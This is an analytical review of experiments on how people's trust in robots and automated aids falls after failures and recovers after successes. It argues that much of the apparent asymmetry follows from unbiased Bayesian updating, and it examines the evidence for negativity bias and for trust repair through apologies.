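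The robot's reaction had a much clearer effect. After planning and grasping failures, people trusted the robot significantly more when it admitted the failure and asked for help (partial awareness) or correctly diagnosed and repaired it (full awareness) than when it carried on regardless. Trust didn't differ significantly between partial and full awareness. Several participants said that the robot's silence left them unsure whether to step in. After a freeze, the robot's reaction made no significant difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that admitting a freeze may even lower trust, because people might otherwise assume the robot is thinking, but the ratings don't establish this.

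The 36 people who saw all three failures ranked freezing as the least severe. Trust after a failure depended on the severity of both that failure and the previous one. Tabatabaei and colleagues write that trust fell more sharply when a failure followed a mild one, and that severe failures have lasting negative effects. Both could be true, since someone who has already lost trust in the robot has less trust left to lose the next time. But the claim that a severe failure reduces trust more after a mild one depends on an interaction between the two severities, and that interaction was not significant.

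### Does the first failure hurt most?

In their review of earlier work, Tabatabaei and colleagues write that trust falls most sharply after the first failure. Their own averages seem to fit this pattern well. Trust dropped by almost a full point after the first failure and hardly changed after the next two.

Another explanation is possible because nobody rated their trust after puzzle 3, in which the robot worked correctly. If this success raised trust from 5.69 to 6.5 and the second failure then lowered it by 0.8, the rating after puzzle 4 would be about 5.7, the same as if neither had any effect. The small rise in trust among people who saw the same mistake again, if it is not due to chance, suggests that something restored trust between the two ratings. A questionnaire after puzzle 3 would have helped to show whether the second failure had no effect or whether trust recovered and then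 fell as much as it had the first time.

Tabatabaei and colleagues credit the claim to Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of a robot whose words didn't match its non-verbal behaviour. Its abstract reports two results, neither of which is about that claim. The mismatches lowered trust overall, and a robot that made a promise and then broke it lost more trust than one that had given a general apology. If anything, the second result suggests the opposite of the claim, because the promise made a later failure reduce trust more.

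The pattern is clearer in a follow-up, *Broken Trust* (2024), in which a human actor took the robot's place. Trust in the actor fell significantly at the first mismatch but not at the repeat, whatever the actor did to repair trust. With the robot, the kind of repair still affected trust after the repeat. The result for the actor is also limited, because the second fall may have been at least as large as the first even though it wasn't statistically significant.

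Other experiments disagree on whether a second failure lowers trust more than the first. In the Berlin experiment, the second wrong diagnosis lowered trust less than the first. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, the first failure lowered trust by 19.5 points and the second by slightly more, although the second happened in a different task. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust after one failure by a robot that guided people, but that result doesn't allow a comparison with a second failure.

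The University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry* (2023), a news item about an experiment on apologies and other ways to repair trust, reports that people become less forgiving after several mistakes. The first failure could still cause the biggest drop in trust, because a later failure can take off fewer points and yet do more lasting harm if less of the loss comes back. To find out which failure hurts trust most, researchers therefore need ratings just before each failure, just after it, and some time later.

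### How an instrument can create or hide an asymmetry

The prompts in the driving experiment asked for the direction of a change in trust. To turn the answers into a curve, the researcher has to decide how far each one moves it, and the simplest choice is one step up or down. If an operator loses 9 points of trust at a failure, regains them over nine successes at one point each, and reports every change, the curve goes down one step and up nine. It ends eight steps above where it started, although the operator's trust has only returned to its original level. The equal steps also hide that the loss was nine times as large as each gain.

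The same prompts can also exaggerate an asymmetry. A gain of one point may be too small to notice, so the operator may answer "no change" nine times in a row. The curve then drops by one step and stays there, even though trust has fully recovered. Which of these errors occurs depends on how small a change people will report.

In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people commanded a remote robot arm that sorted cargo on a simulated space station, and they could move a slider next to the video whenever they liked to show how much their trust had changed. When nobody moves the slider, the person's trust may be steady, or they may be watching the arm and have forgotten to update it. A dropped item gives them a reason to move the slider, but a tenth successful pick probably doesn't. If so, the record would show prompt falls and late, sudden rises even in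 someone whose trust had been growing all along. Trust would also appear to have inertia, because a forgotten slider keeps its last value.

Collecting a rating after each event removes the ambiguity of silence, but the range of the scale can still distort the comparison between successes and failures. The tangram participants rated their trust at 6.66 out of 7 before anything went wrong, so a further success could have raised it by at most 0.34 points, while a failure could have lowered it by up to 5.66. The first failure lowered it by 0.97, almost three times the largest possible gain. Even if people reacted equally strongly to success and failure, the ratings couldn't have shown it from that starting point. A ceiling can also hide a real loss of trust, because an operator whose trust is well above what a 7 requires may lose much of it after a failure and still rate the robot 7.

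In the study of facial expressions, participants gave their first rating before they had worked with the robot and their second after it had completed a job and shown a happy face. The gain of 11.2 points therefore combines the effects of meeting the robot, seeing it succeed and seeing it smile. Comparing that gain with the 19.5 points lost at the failure doesn't cleanly show how much a success raises trust relative to how much a failure lowers it.

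All these instruments interrupt the operator to some degree, and the interruption does more harm at some moments than at others. A driver whose robot has just taken a wrong turn has to correct it, listen to a warning and perhaps switch modes. If the driver puts off answering the prompt until the robot is back on course, the measured drop in trust may be smaller and later than the real one. A question straight after a failure can have the opposite effect, because it draws attention to a mistake the driver might otherwise have dismissed. Betting on the robot's next attempt requires a decision instead of a rating, but people still have to stop to place the bet. The two measures that Kaniarasu and colleagues proposed avoid the interruption, but they record only drivers who switch modes.

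## How much more does a failure move trust than a success, and is that a bias?

The process-control experiments included too few failures for a reliable comparison with successes. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle gave some participants 12 failures in 40 trials and asked for a trust rating after every trial.

### Forty trials with an imperfect aid

Seventy-five adults, 23 years old on average, looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing what they knew about four famous people, so that they wouldn't remember the pictures too well. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw one of the pictures next to a new one and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice and learned whether it was right. Finally, they rated their trust in the aid on a slider from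 "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", scored from 0 to 100.

The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. Since there were only two pictures to choose from, they could also work out from the feedback on their final answer whether the aid had been right.

The researchers sorted the trials by whether the participant's first choice, the aid's recommendation and the participant's final choice were right. Participants almost never agreed with the aid and then switched to the other picture, so the researchers dropped the two combinations in which that happened. The other six produced these average changes in trust:

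| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

Yang, Schemanske and Searle compared trials in which the participant made the same choices, to isolate the effect of the aid. When participants were wrong both times, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a right one raised it by 1.6. When they were right both times, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a right one raised it by 1.2. The falls were 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as the rises, and both differences were highly significant.

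These comparisons are imperfect because, even when a participant's choice stays the same, whether it agrees with the aid depends on what the aid recommends. But participants who were wrong both times had agreed with the aid when it lost their trust, while those who were right both times had disagreed with it, so agreement can't explain both falls.

Wrong advice also lowered trust more when participants followed it. When participants had first chosen correctly, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own (p = 0.01). The researchers call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when participants followed it and by 1.6 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people like to credit themselves for a good result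 and so give the aid less credit than it deserves.

Participants chose when to follow the aid. They probably followed it more readily when they trusted it more, so they had more trust to lose on those trials. But if drops in trust are proportional to its level, trust would have to be about a third higher on those trials to explain the whole difference. That is a large difference for one person's ratings over about ten minutes, so there is probably some outcome bias.

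The change in trust also depended on whether the participant's own first choice was correct. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the first choice was wrong and by 1.2 when it was correct. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when the first choice was correct and by 4.2 when it was wrong, although this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The researchers attribute both differences to a contrast effect, in which one stimulus distorts the judgement of another, and treat them as signs of irrationality.

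The participants may have been reacting sensibly, using their own success to judge how hard each choice was. If someone recognises a picture at once, the choice was probably easy, and an aid that fails on easy choices is worse than one that fails only on hard ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite earlier findings that failures on easy tasks damage trust more.

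### Why the falls have to be larger

Part of the ratio of about three follows from arithmetic, so its full size can't be taken as evidence that people overreact to failures. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* doesn't make this argument.

Suppose a machine has reliability $r$, a success raises trust by $u$ points on average, and a failure lowers it by $d$. Over $N$ trials, trust changes by about

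$$N\,[\,r u - (1-r)\,d\,]$$

If trust ends the run where it began, the rises and falls must cancel, so

$$\frac{d}{u} = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

For trust to stay level over time, the average fall after a failure must be 2.3 times the average rise after a success at 70% reliability, 4 times at 80% and 9 times at 90%. These ratios follow from how often the machine fails, not from how people think. If each fall were only as big as each rise, trust in a machine that usually works would soon hit the top of the scale.

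The argument only works if trust is roughly steady, and in a short run it may not be. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), trust rose overall at both 30% and 90% reliability, even though each negative event had 1.5 times the effect of a positive one. The total trust lost was 0.53 times the total gained at 30% reliability and 0.13 times at 90%.

The paper attributes these low ratios to the scarcity of failures. That can't be the whole explanation, because at 50% reliability failures are as common as successes. The ratio should then have been 1.5, but it was 0.37. Some other part of the simulation must have reduced the losses or increased the gains.

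In the picture experiment, Yang, Schemanske and Searle found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust, so they combined the three groups. To check whether trust was steady, the table below works backwards from each group's trust after the last trial. It assumes that a success adds 1.5 points and a failure removes 4.3 in every group, roughly in line with the averages above.

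| Reliability | Fall-to-rise ratio for steady trust | Expected change over the run | Trust after trial 40 | Implied trust at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | −9 | 56.6 | 66 |
| 80% | 4 | +13 | 73.8 | 61 |
| 90% | 9 | +36 | 81.6 | 46 |

The implied starting points are 20 points apart, which is hard to believe because the groups scored almost the same on a survey of general willingness to trust machines (72.6, 69.4 and 69.4). The changes probably differed between groups, perhaps with smaller rises at 90% because trust was already high, and 75 people split three ways were too few to detect the difference. If so, the overall ratio of about three combines a smaller ratio at 70% with a larger one at 90%. Separate averages for each group would show whether this is right.

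### What an unbiased learner would do

The cancellation argument shows that large falls are unavoidable when trust is steady, but not how they come about. One explanation starts with a person who estimates a machine's success rate from its record and counts every outcome exactly once.

Statisticians often describe such a learner's uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. For a learner who starts with no opinion, these are simply the number of successes, $\alpha$, and the number of failures, $\beta$. The estimated success rate is

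$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

After nine successes and one failure, the estimate is 9/10, or 0.90. Another success would raise it to 10/11, or 0.909, while a failure would cut it to 9/11, or 0.818. The fall of 0.082 is nine times the rise of 0.009. After that failure, the learner needs nine successes in a row to get back to 0.90 (18/20). A plot of these estimates would show trust lost in one trial and regained over nine, although the learner has no bias.

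In general, the fall after a failure is $T/(1-T)$ times the rise after a success, which equals $r/(1-r)$ once the estimate $T$ matches the machine's reliability $r$. The simple inertia rule gives the same ratio, but the Beta learner's steps shrink as evidence builds up. After 90 successes and 10 failures, a failure removes 0.009 and a success adds 0.001. The ratio is still nine, but a failure now lowers the estimate much less than it would have early on.

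The result doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. If someone expects to think better of a robot after its next attempt, they should already think better of it now. An unbiased learner's expected change of mind is therefore always zero. If the learner gives success a probability of $p$, then for any belief about the robot,

$$p \times \text{rise} = (1-p) \times \text{fall}$$

so the fall is larger whenever the learner thinks success more likely than failure.

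This can produce a large asymmetry even in someone who has no opinion of the robot. Suppose the grocery arm's supervisor thinks there is a 50% chance that the technician's repair worked. If it worked, the arm will complete 99% of easy picks, and if it didn't, 70%. The supervisor should be about 59% sure the repair worked after one success, but only 3% sure after one failure. The rise is 9 points and the fall is 47 because even a faulty arm completes most easy picks, while a repaired one almost never fails.

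Most of the asymmetry in the picture experiment is what an unbiased learner would show. Trust after the last trial averaged about 71 across the three groups, and an unbiased learner at that level would lose 2.4 times as much trust after a failure as they gained after a success. The observed ratios were 2.6 and 3.1. The rest of the asymmetry could come from people giving failures about 10 to 30% more weight than successes. This estimate is rough because it treats the slider as a probability of success and uses trust at the end of the run, as the paper doesn't give the average during it.

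The ratings in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* allow the same check with a robot and equal numbers of successes and failures. In the second task, trust rose from 65.2 to 74.2 after the robot succeeded, then fell to 54.1 after it failed. The fall was more than twice as large as the rise, but trust also had further to fall. The success closed 26% of the gap to 100, and the failure closed 27% of the gap to 0. In the first task, the success closed 32% and the failure 25%. Participants don't seem to have given the failures extra weight, although the robot's happy face may have boosted the gains.

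Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, come closest to stating the general point. They model trust with a Beta distribution and derive the condition under which a failure changes trust more than a success does. If failures and successes have equal weight, the condition is that trust is above one half. They don't discuss this case. They treat the greater effect of failures as an established property of trust and reproduce it by giving failures more weight.

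*Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025), a paper on organisations that both cooperate and compete, claims that standard Bayesian models fail to capture the asymmetry between failures and successes because they give good and bad evidence equal and opposite effects. These models do add one to the count for either kind of outcome. But trust is the ratio of the counts, and the same addition changes that ratio by different amounts.

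### Evidence for a real bias

People may still be biased. Psychologists have found that people tend to give bad information more weight than good, which is called negativity bias. Eiser and White's *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006) describes this bias as the standard explanation for why trust seems easier to lose than to gain.

Much of the evidence is about trust in people who manage risks. Eiser and White describe a study in which Slovic and colleagues gave participants 45 good or bad statements about how a nuclear power plant was run, such as how well it kept records. The bad statements lowered trust in the managers more than the good ones raised it. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same pattern among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food.

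These results may be harder to explain without a bias than those from the picture experiment. An unbiased learner loses more trust from bad news than they gain from good news only if they expected good news. In Eiser and White's own surveys about mobile phones and contaminated land, people had little trust in business and government. Someone who expects a company to be careless should learn more from evidence that it is careful. If the people who read about the nuclear plant had low expectations and still reacted more strongly to bad news, that would be evidence of a real negativity bias.

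However, the good and bad statements may not have been equally informative. Even a badly run plant is likely to have some records in order, whereas poor records suggest a deeper problem. Similarly, Eiser and White cite research showing that people need more examples of good behaviour to judge someone honest than of bad behaviour to judge them dishonest. This makes sense, because dishonest people also tell the truth most of the time.

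In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) sees conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that destroy trust. He doesn't attribute distrust to ignorance or irrationality.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear and food industries and gives evidence that people's initial trust matters as well as whether the news is good or bad. Eiser and White explain that people more readily accept news that fits what they already believe. If this also applies to machines, operators with high trust would play down failures, which works against negativity bias, while those with low trust would play down successes, which adds to it. An experiment whose participants start with high trust might therefore find little bias even if distrustful operators have a strong one.

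### Expecting a perfect machine

With automation, researchers often give a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that a machine will make no mistakes. When the machine makes one, people lower their estimate of its reliability too much and become less willing to use it.

But a person can start with a mistaken expectation of a machine and still react to its failures without bias. Someone who gives it a 99% chance of success should lose 99 times as much trust after a failure as they gain after a success. If 99% is too high, their estimate should then fall towards the machine's true reliability and settle there.

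Zhang and colleagues report that people often end up underestimating a system's true reliability. High expectations alone can't explain this. In one of the experiments they review, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an aid for a simulated warehouse was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, though it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those told 90% estimated its reliability fairly accurately, while those told 60% or 75% guessed too low.

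People who had heard 60% may not have fully abandoned that figure. The results from people who had heard 75% are more informative, because they knew the correct figure and saw the aid perform at that level, yet still underestimated it, which an unbiased learner would have had no reason to do. They may have given failures extra weight, or they may have remembered failures better because failures stand out more.

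The level at which trust settles is a better sign of bias than the ratio of falls to rises. Suppose someone counts every failure twice while using a machine that is 80% reliable. Their trust will settle at about 67 instead of 80, but each fall will still be four times as large as each rise, just as it would be for an unbiased person. The ratio can't show which of them is biased because, once trust has settled, rises and falls must cancel out for both.

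In the picture experiment, the three groups' trust after the last trial was 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 out of 100, below the aid's reliability in every group. If trust had settled at those levels, and the slider measured the success rate participants expected, they would have been giving each failure 1.4 to 2 times the weight of a success. That is more bias than the sizes of the rises and falls suggested, but the estimate is probably too high because trust seems to have still been rising in the two groups with the more reliable aids. A participant can also expect an aid to be right 80% of the time without rating their trust in it at 80 out of 100.

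Guo and Yang provide more direct evidence. They fitted their Beta model to the ratings of 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, and found extra weight on failures for most participants. The model already allows for trust having further to fall than to rise, so this extra weight is evidence that something else also makes failures count more.

Four of the 39 participants, whom Guo and Yang call "disbelievers", almost always reported very low trust, although the drones were right at least 70% of the time. The model can match their ratings only by weighting failures very heavily or by assuming strong initial distrust. These four would inflate any average, but they are too few to explain a pattern found in most people. Another simulated surveillance experiment, with 130 participants, looked for personal characteristics associated with different patterns of change in trust.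 *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024) describes these links as poorly understood.

### When errors cost more than successes gain

A large fall in trust may also reflect the damage a failure does. If a failed pick breaks a jar, people may lower their trust rating because of the damage, although strictly it should affect only whether the supervisor relies on the arm. Lee and See's definition of trust includes having something to lose, so a lower rating after a damaging mistake isn't clearly wrong.

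The outcome effect in the picture experiment suggests that people do this. Participants received a bonus for good performance, and the same mistake by the aid reduced their trust in it more when it led them to a wrong answer. The researchers call this irrational because the outcome also depended on the participant. That criticism is fair if the rating is supposed to measure how good the aid is, but less fair if participants were rating how well it had served them.

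In safety work, the kind of error matters as well as how serious it is. Eiser and White sorted experts' judgements into hits, misses and false alarms, and identified false alarms as a kind of error that increases trust. A model that treats every error as a failure would predict a fall in trust instead. A robot that stops for an obstacle that isn't there could also gain trust, since its owner might see the stop as a sign of caution.

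### How to tell the accounts apart

The obvious test for bias would use a machine that succeeds and fails equally often, with people who expect exactly that. An unbiased learner's trust would rise after a success by as much as it fell after a failure, so larger falls would show that people give failures extra weight.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) used a similar design. Two hundred people watched moving dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and how confident the AI was. They judged whether the AI was right, then learned the truth. Over 50 trials, the AI was right about half the time in all four groups, but its confidence was related to its accuracy differently in each. For example, it was overconfident in one group and underconfident in another.

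Li and Steyvers fitted a model to people's judgements to estimate how quickly they adjusted their baseline trust, meaning their tendency to believe the AI whatever its stated confidence. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. The rates were closer together in the other two groups. The model scales each adjustment to how surprising the outcome was, so these differences aren't caused by trust having further to fall.

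A constant negativity bias would have produced faster learning from errors in every group. Li and Steyvers conclude instead that people learn most from the outcomes that are most informative about the AI, such as a mistake made with high confidence. Alternatively, the model may have assigned the higher learning rate to whichever outcomes corrected trust, lowering it for the overconfident AI and raising it for the underconfident one. Either way, the results count against the idea that people always give failures more weight.

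These results don't rule out a bias in people who depend on a machine. Participants earned a cent each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right or wrong, so its errors didn't cost them money. They also didn't rate their trust. The model suggests that they initially expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence, so they didn't start out neutral.

A version with a robot arm could fix these problems. Participants would first learn from practice that the arm completes half its picks. They would then rate their trust after each pick, with successes and failures in random order. In one condition, a failure would lose as many points as a success earned, and in a second condition it would lose more. If trust fell more after failures than it rose after successes only in the second condition, the cause would be the larger penalty for failure.

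An arm that works only 20% of the time would give a stronger test. An unbiased learner who knew this would gain four times as much trust from a success as they lost from a failure, so larger falls than rises would be strong evidence of bias. Researchers rarely study such unreliable machines. Yang, Schemanske and Searle set 70% as their minimum because earlier work suggested that less reliable automation can make people perform worse than they would alone. But above 50%, both biased and unbiased people who know the machine's record will lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success.

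Researchers could also test for bias with a reliable machine by asking people, before each attempt, how likely it is to succeed. If someone says 80%, an unbiased reaction to a failure is four times as large as the reaction to a success, and a higher ratio means that person is giving failures extra weight. Participants in Guo and Yang's drone data rated both the drones' reliability and their own trust after every trial, so a first test may not need a new experiment. Comparing the two ratings could also show where any bias lies. If people's estimates of reliability change as they should but their trust falls further, they have understood how good the machine is and are reacting to the consequences of its failure.

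## How quickly and how completely does trust recover?

In the process-control experiments, recovery from one failure took from one or two trials to 15 or more correct diagnoses. Recent experiments found an even wider range. In one, people never came to trust an aid, even after it had improved to the point of making no mistakes. In another, people who had just watched a robot fail rated it above their first guess after only two successes.

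### An aid that improved while trust fell

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked 98 people to play geologists who sort soil samples by colour. On each trial, an automated aid recommended "blue" or "orange". Participants then saw an image of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, for 1.2 seconds and chose the more common colour. For 53 people, the aid was right on half of the first 50 trials and improved by ten percentage points every 50 trials, until it was always right in the sixth and last block. For the other 45, it started at 100% and worsened to 50%. Everyone rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials.

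Trust in the worsening aid rose a little at first and then fell. But trust in the improving aid also fell, and it didn't rise even in the final block. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that was right 70% of the time at first, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used an unreliable system, and they advise against introducing automation before it is good enough. However, during the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the others trusted their 50% aid, and their trust was falling. Low initial trust therefore didn't prevent trust from growing later.

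Nobody told the participants whether they or the aid had been right. Their only evidence was whether the aid agreed with what they thought they saw. If a person alone is right with probability $q$, the aid is right with probability $r$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$A = rq + (1-r)(1-q) = (1-q) + r(2q-1)$$

Someone who is right 70% of the time agrees with a coin-tossing aid on 50% of trials and with a perfect aid on 70%. On the other 30%, they can't tell whether they or the perfect aid is wrong. For someone who is right 60% of the time ($q$ = 0.6), agreement rises only from 50% to 60% over the whole experiment.

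The formula may also explain why trust followed reliability more closely when participants were more confident in their own ability. If the more confident participants were also more accurate, agreement between their answers and the aid's gave them better evidence about the aid.

Weak evidence would explain nearly flat trust but not a decline, because agreement never falls as an aid improves. One possible cause of the decline is that trust started too high. Suppose trust begins at 70 and closes a fifth of its gap to the observed agreement in each block, with $q$ at 0.7. It falls to about 62 by the fourth block, then rises to between 64 and 65 by the end. This reproduces most of the decline without any special resistance to recovery, but it also predicts a late upturn that didn't happen.

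The Dalhousie University researchers who ran the experiment suggest that people decided early on that the advice wasn't worth considering and stopped checking it, so they would have had no reason to notice the improvement. This explanation is incomplete, because people's answers became more accurate as the aid improved, so they must have followed its advice at least some of the time.

### Feedback after every trial

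If people couldn't tell that the aid had improved, showing them the right answers should help. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the colour task with 80 people and the same two reliability sequences, and showed the true answer after every trial. They expected trust to rise or fall with the aid's reliability.

People who began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, and trust didn't change significantly from block to block in either group. By the last block, the first group's aid had fallen to 50% reliability, but they apparently still trusted it more than the other group trusted an aid that was always right. People's trust at the same level of reliability differed depending on what they had experienced before, but 50 trials at each level are too few to tell a long lag from lasting hysteresis.

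Holland and Neyedli's test may overstate the evidence for a difference between the two groups. With 80 people in two groups, a comparison between the groups has at most 78 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the test has about chance variation. Holland and Neyedli report 452, which suggests that the test treated each person's six block averages as if they came from different people. In the worst case, where each person's six averages were identical, correcting this would reduce the test statistic from 28.1 to about 4.9, which is still significant at about p = 0.03. Treating the averages as if they came from different people would also make changes from block to block harder to detect, so the finding that trust stayed constant is less certain too.

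Even so, trust moved much less than it should have. A person who counts every trial equally would see the improving aid's overall record rise from 50% to 75% and the worsening aid's fall from 100% to 75%, and would finish with the same opinion of both. The participants seem to have given extra weight to their first impressions. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment with a simulated robot, found that people judge a robot's reliability before they have enough evidence.

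Starting with a perfect aid can also do harm. Participants' accuracy tracked the aid's reliability in both groups, but more closely in the group that started with the perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli infer that this group had grown complacent and kept following the aid as it became less reliable.

Starting at 50% accuracy is also an unusually harsh test, because an aid that is right half the time in a choice between two colours is no better than guessing. A grocery arm that completes half its picks still does half the work, so its supervisor has some reason to keep using it and would be more likely to notice when it improves.

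### One failure, then two successes

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines recovery after a single failure. In an online experiment, 326 people watched three videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a fair coin, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. After the last video, they judged the robot's chances once more, without betting.

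The researchers scored perceived reliability from −5 to 5, with no zero. The score was a person's confidence in their choice, counted as positive if they chose the robot and negative if they chose the coin. The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed immediately by a success. The other two videos always showed successes. The table gives the average change in score after the first video.

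| What went wrong | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: the arm pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: the arm froze for 15 seconds and returned to rest | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: it put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: it put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: it put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |

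A success with no failure before it raised the score by 1.31. The six outcomes that included a success did not differ significantly from one another, so a robot that failed before finishing the job did not score measurably lower than one that succeeded without failing.

The ranking of the failures is less certain. Each average has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9, and the differences among the five failures narrowly miss significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.05). The thermos result probably doesn't mean that people forgave the robot, since 42% of those in the thermos conditions thought it had succeeded.

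The tangram robot and the arm in the video paused for the same length of time, but the arm then gave up, while Tabatabaei and colleagues had programmed the tangram robot to place its piece. This difference may explain why the arm's lapse caused a large drop, even though people in the tangram experiment ranked freezing as the mildest failure. The tangram pause is more like the lapse that ended in success, which raised the score by 1.60. This evidence suggests that people mind a pause much less than an unfinished job.

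After the two further successes, average scores in every condition were higher than at the first bet, and 95% of participants favoured the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Violette and colleagues conclude that success alone restores perceived reliability, without an apology or explanation.

That is a fair description, but the standard of recovery is low. People placed the first bet after reading a description and seeing a photograph, so the baseline was a guess about an unknown robot. Take an unbiased learner whose initial estimate $m$ counts for as much as $n$ earlier trials. After one failure and two successes, the estimate is

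$$\frac{nm+2}{n+3}$$

which is higher than $m$ whenever $m$ is below two-thirds. Anyone who expected less than that from the robot should think better of it after seeing it succeed twice in three attempts. A supervisor who has watched an arm work for months starts from a much higher level, and for them the same three attempts are bad news.

A gap of 0.70 also remained at the end. People whose first video showed only a failure finished at 3.88, and everyone else at 4.58. This gap doesn't isolate the lasting effect of a failure, because about five-sixths of the higher-scoring group had also seen a failure, followed by a success in the same video, and everyone in that group had seen one more success than the others. An unbiased learner who started at 50%, and gave that starting estimate the weight of two trials, would end at 60% after a failure and two successes and at 67% after a failure and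 three. To measure the long-term effect of a failure, researchers would have to show both groups the same number of successes and keep measuring until the gap closed or stopped shrinking.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ most obviously in how much bad experience people had. Violette and colleagues showed people one failure. In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, the aid that improved from 50% made about 75 errors in 250 trials, a record of 70%, before it became perfect. Someone who counted every trial equally would need to see 500 correct answers in a row before that record reached 90%, but the perfect block lasted only 50 trials.

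A single failure is also easier to explain away. One participant who had seen the marker mistake wrote, after two successes, that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved". When an aid errs in half its trials, then 40%, then 30%, people never see a point at which the fault is clearly gone, so they may reasonably treat the errors as typical of the aid.

Visibility matters too. Anyone can see whether a bottle lands in the bin, whereas participants in the first colour experiments had to guess whether the aid was right. Holland and Neyedli removed the need to guess and trust still didn't follow reliability, so visible outcomes may be necessary for a quick recovery but aren't sufficient.

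The measures differ as well. A person who thinks the robot will succeed 55% of the time should bet on it against a coin, but may still disagree with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". The betting score also exaggerates changes around the 50% mark. If someone switches from the robot to the coin with a confidence of 3 each time, their score drops by 6 points, although their estimate of the robot's chances may have fallen only from 55% to 45%. Two successes can just as easily reverse the whole drop. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, also found in a companion experiment that people's use of an aid can follow its reliability when their ratings don't.

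The people who bet on the robot were spectators, so they saw its two successes whether or not they had bet on it. A supervisor, however, can intervene. Violette and colleagues point out that someone who sees the arm reach for a stapler may stop it, turning a mistake that would have ended in success into a plain failure. A supervisor who then keeps control sees no successes from the robot. The quick recovery of trust in the videos is therefore close to a best case for supervised robots.

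Long experience can also raise trust in a robot that doesn't improve. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe earlier work in which trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same, and in which professional dancers came to trust an erratic robot as they learned to anticipate its behavior. These people presumably learned when to expect problems, which participants in a short online experiment don't have time to do.

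### Apologies, explanations, promises and second attempts

Robots can also try to regain trust through what they say. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguishes four strategies. An apology expresses regret, a denial puts the blame elsewhere, an explanation gives the reason for the failure, and a promise commits the robot to doing better. He also divides perceived trustworthiness into ability (whether the robot is competent), integrity (whether it is honest and keeps to its principles) and benevolence (whether it acts without selfish motives). A strategy may improve one of these without changing the others.

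*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports that trust recovered only partly after a robot apologized. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that carried a small screen and a speaker. The robot fetched foam bricks in a delivery task and counted them in a second task. After each failure, it showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. It regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Both gains shrank by less than a point after a short pause for reflection.

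The gain was largest for items about warmth and communication. In the delivery task, ratings on these items fell to the mid-60s after the failure and rose to the high 70s after the apology, above their starting level. Competence ratings fell to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s, so participants still doubted the robot's work after it apologised.

Every participant received the apology, so we can't tell how much of the lost trust would have returned without it. Some may have reported more trust simply because they answered the same questions again a little later. After one failure, 90% would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% would after two failures and two apologies.

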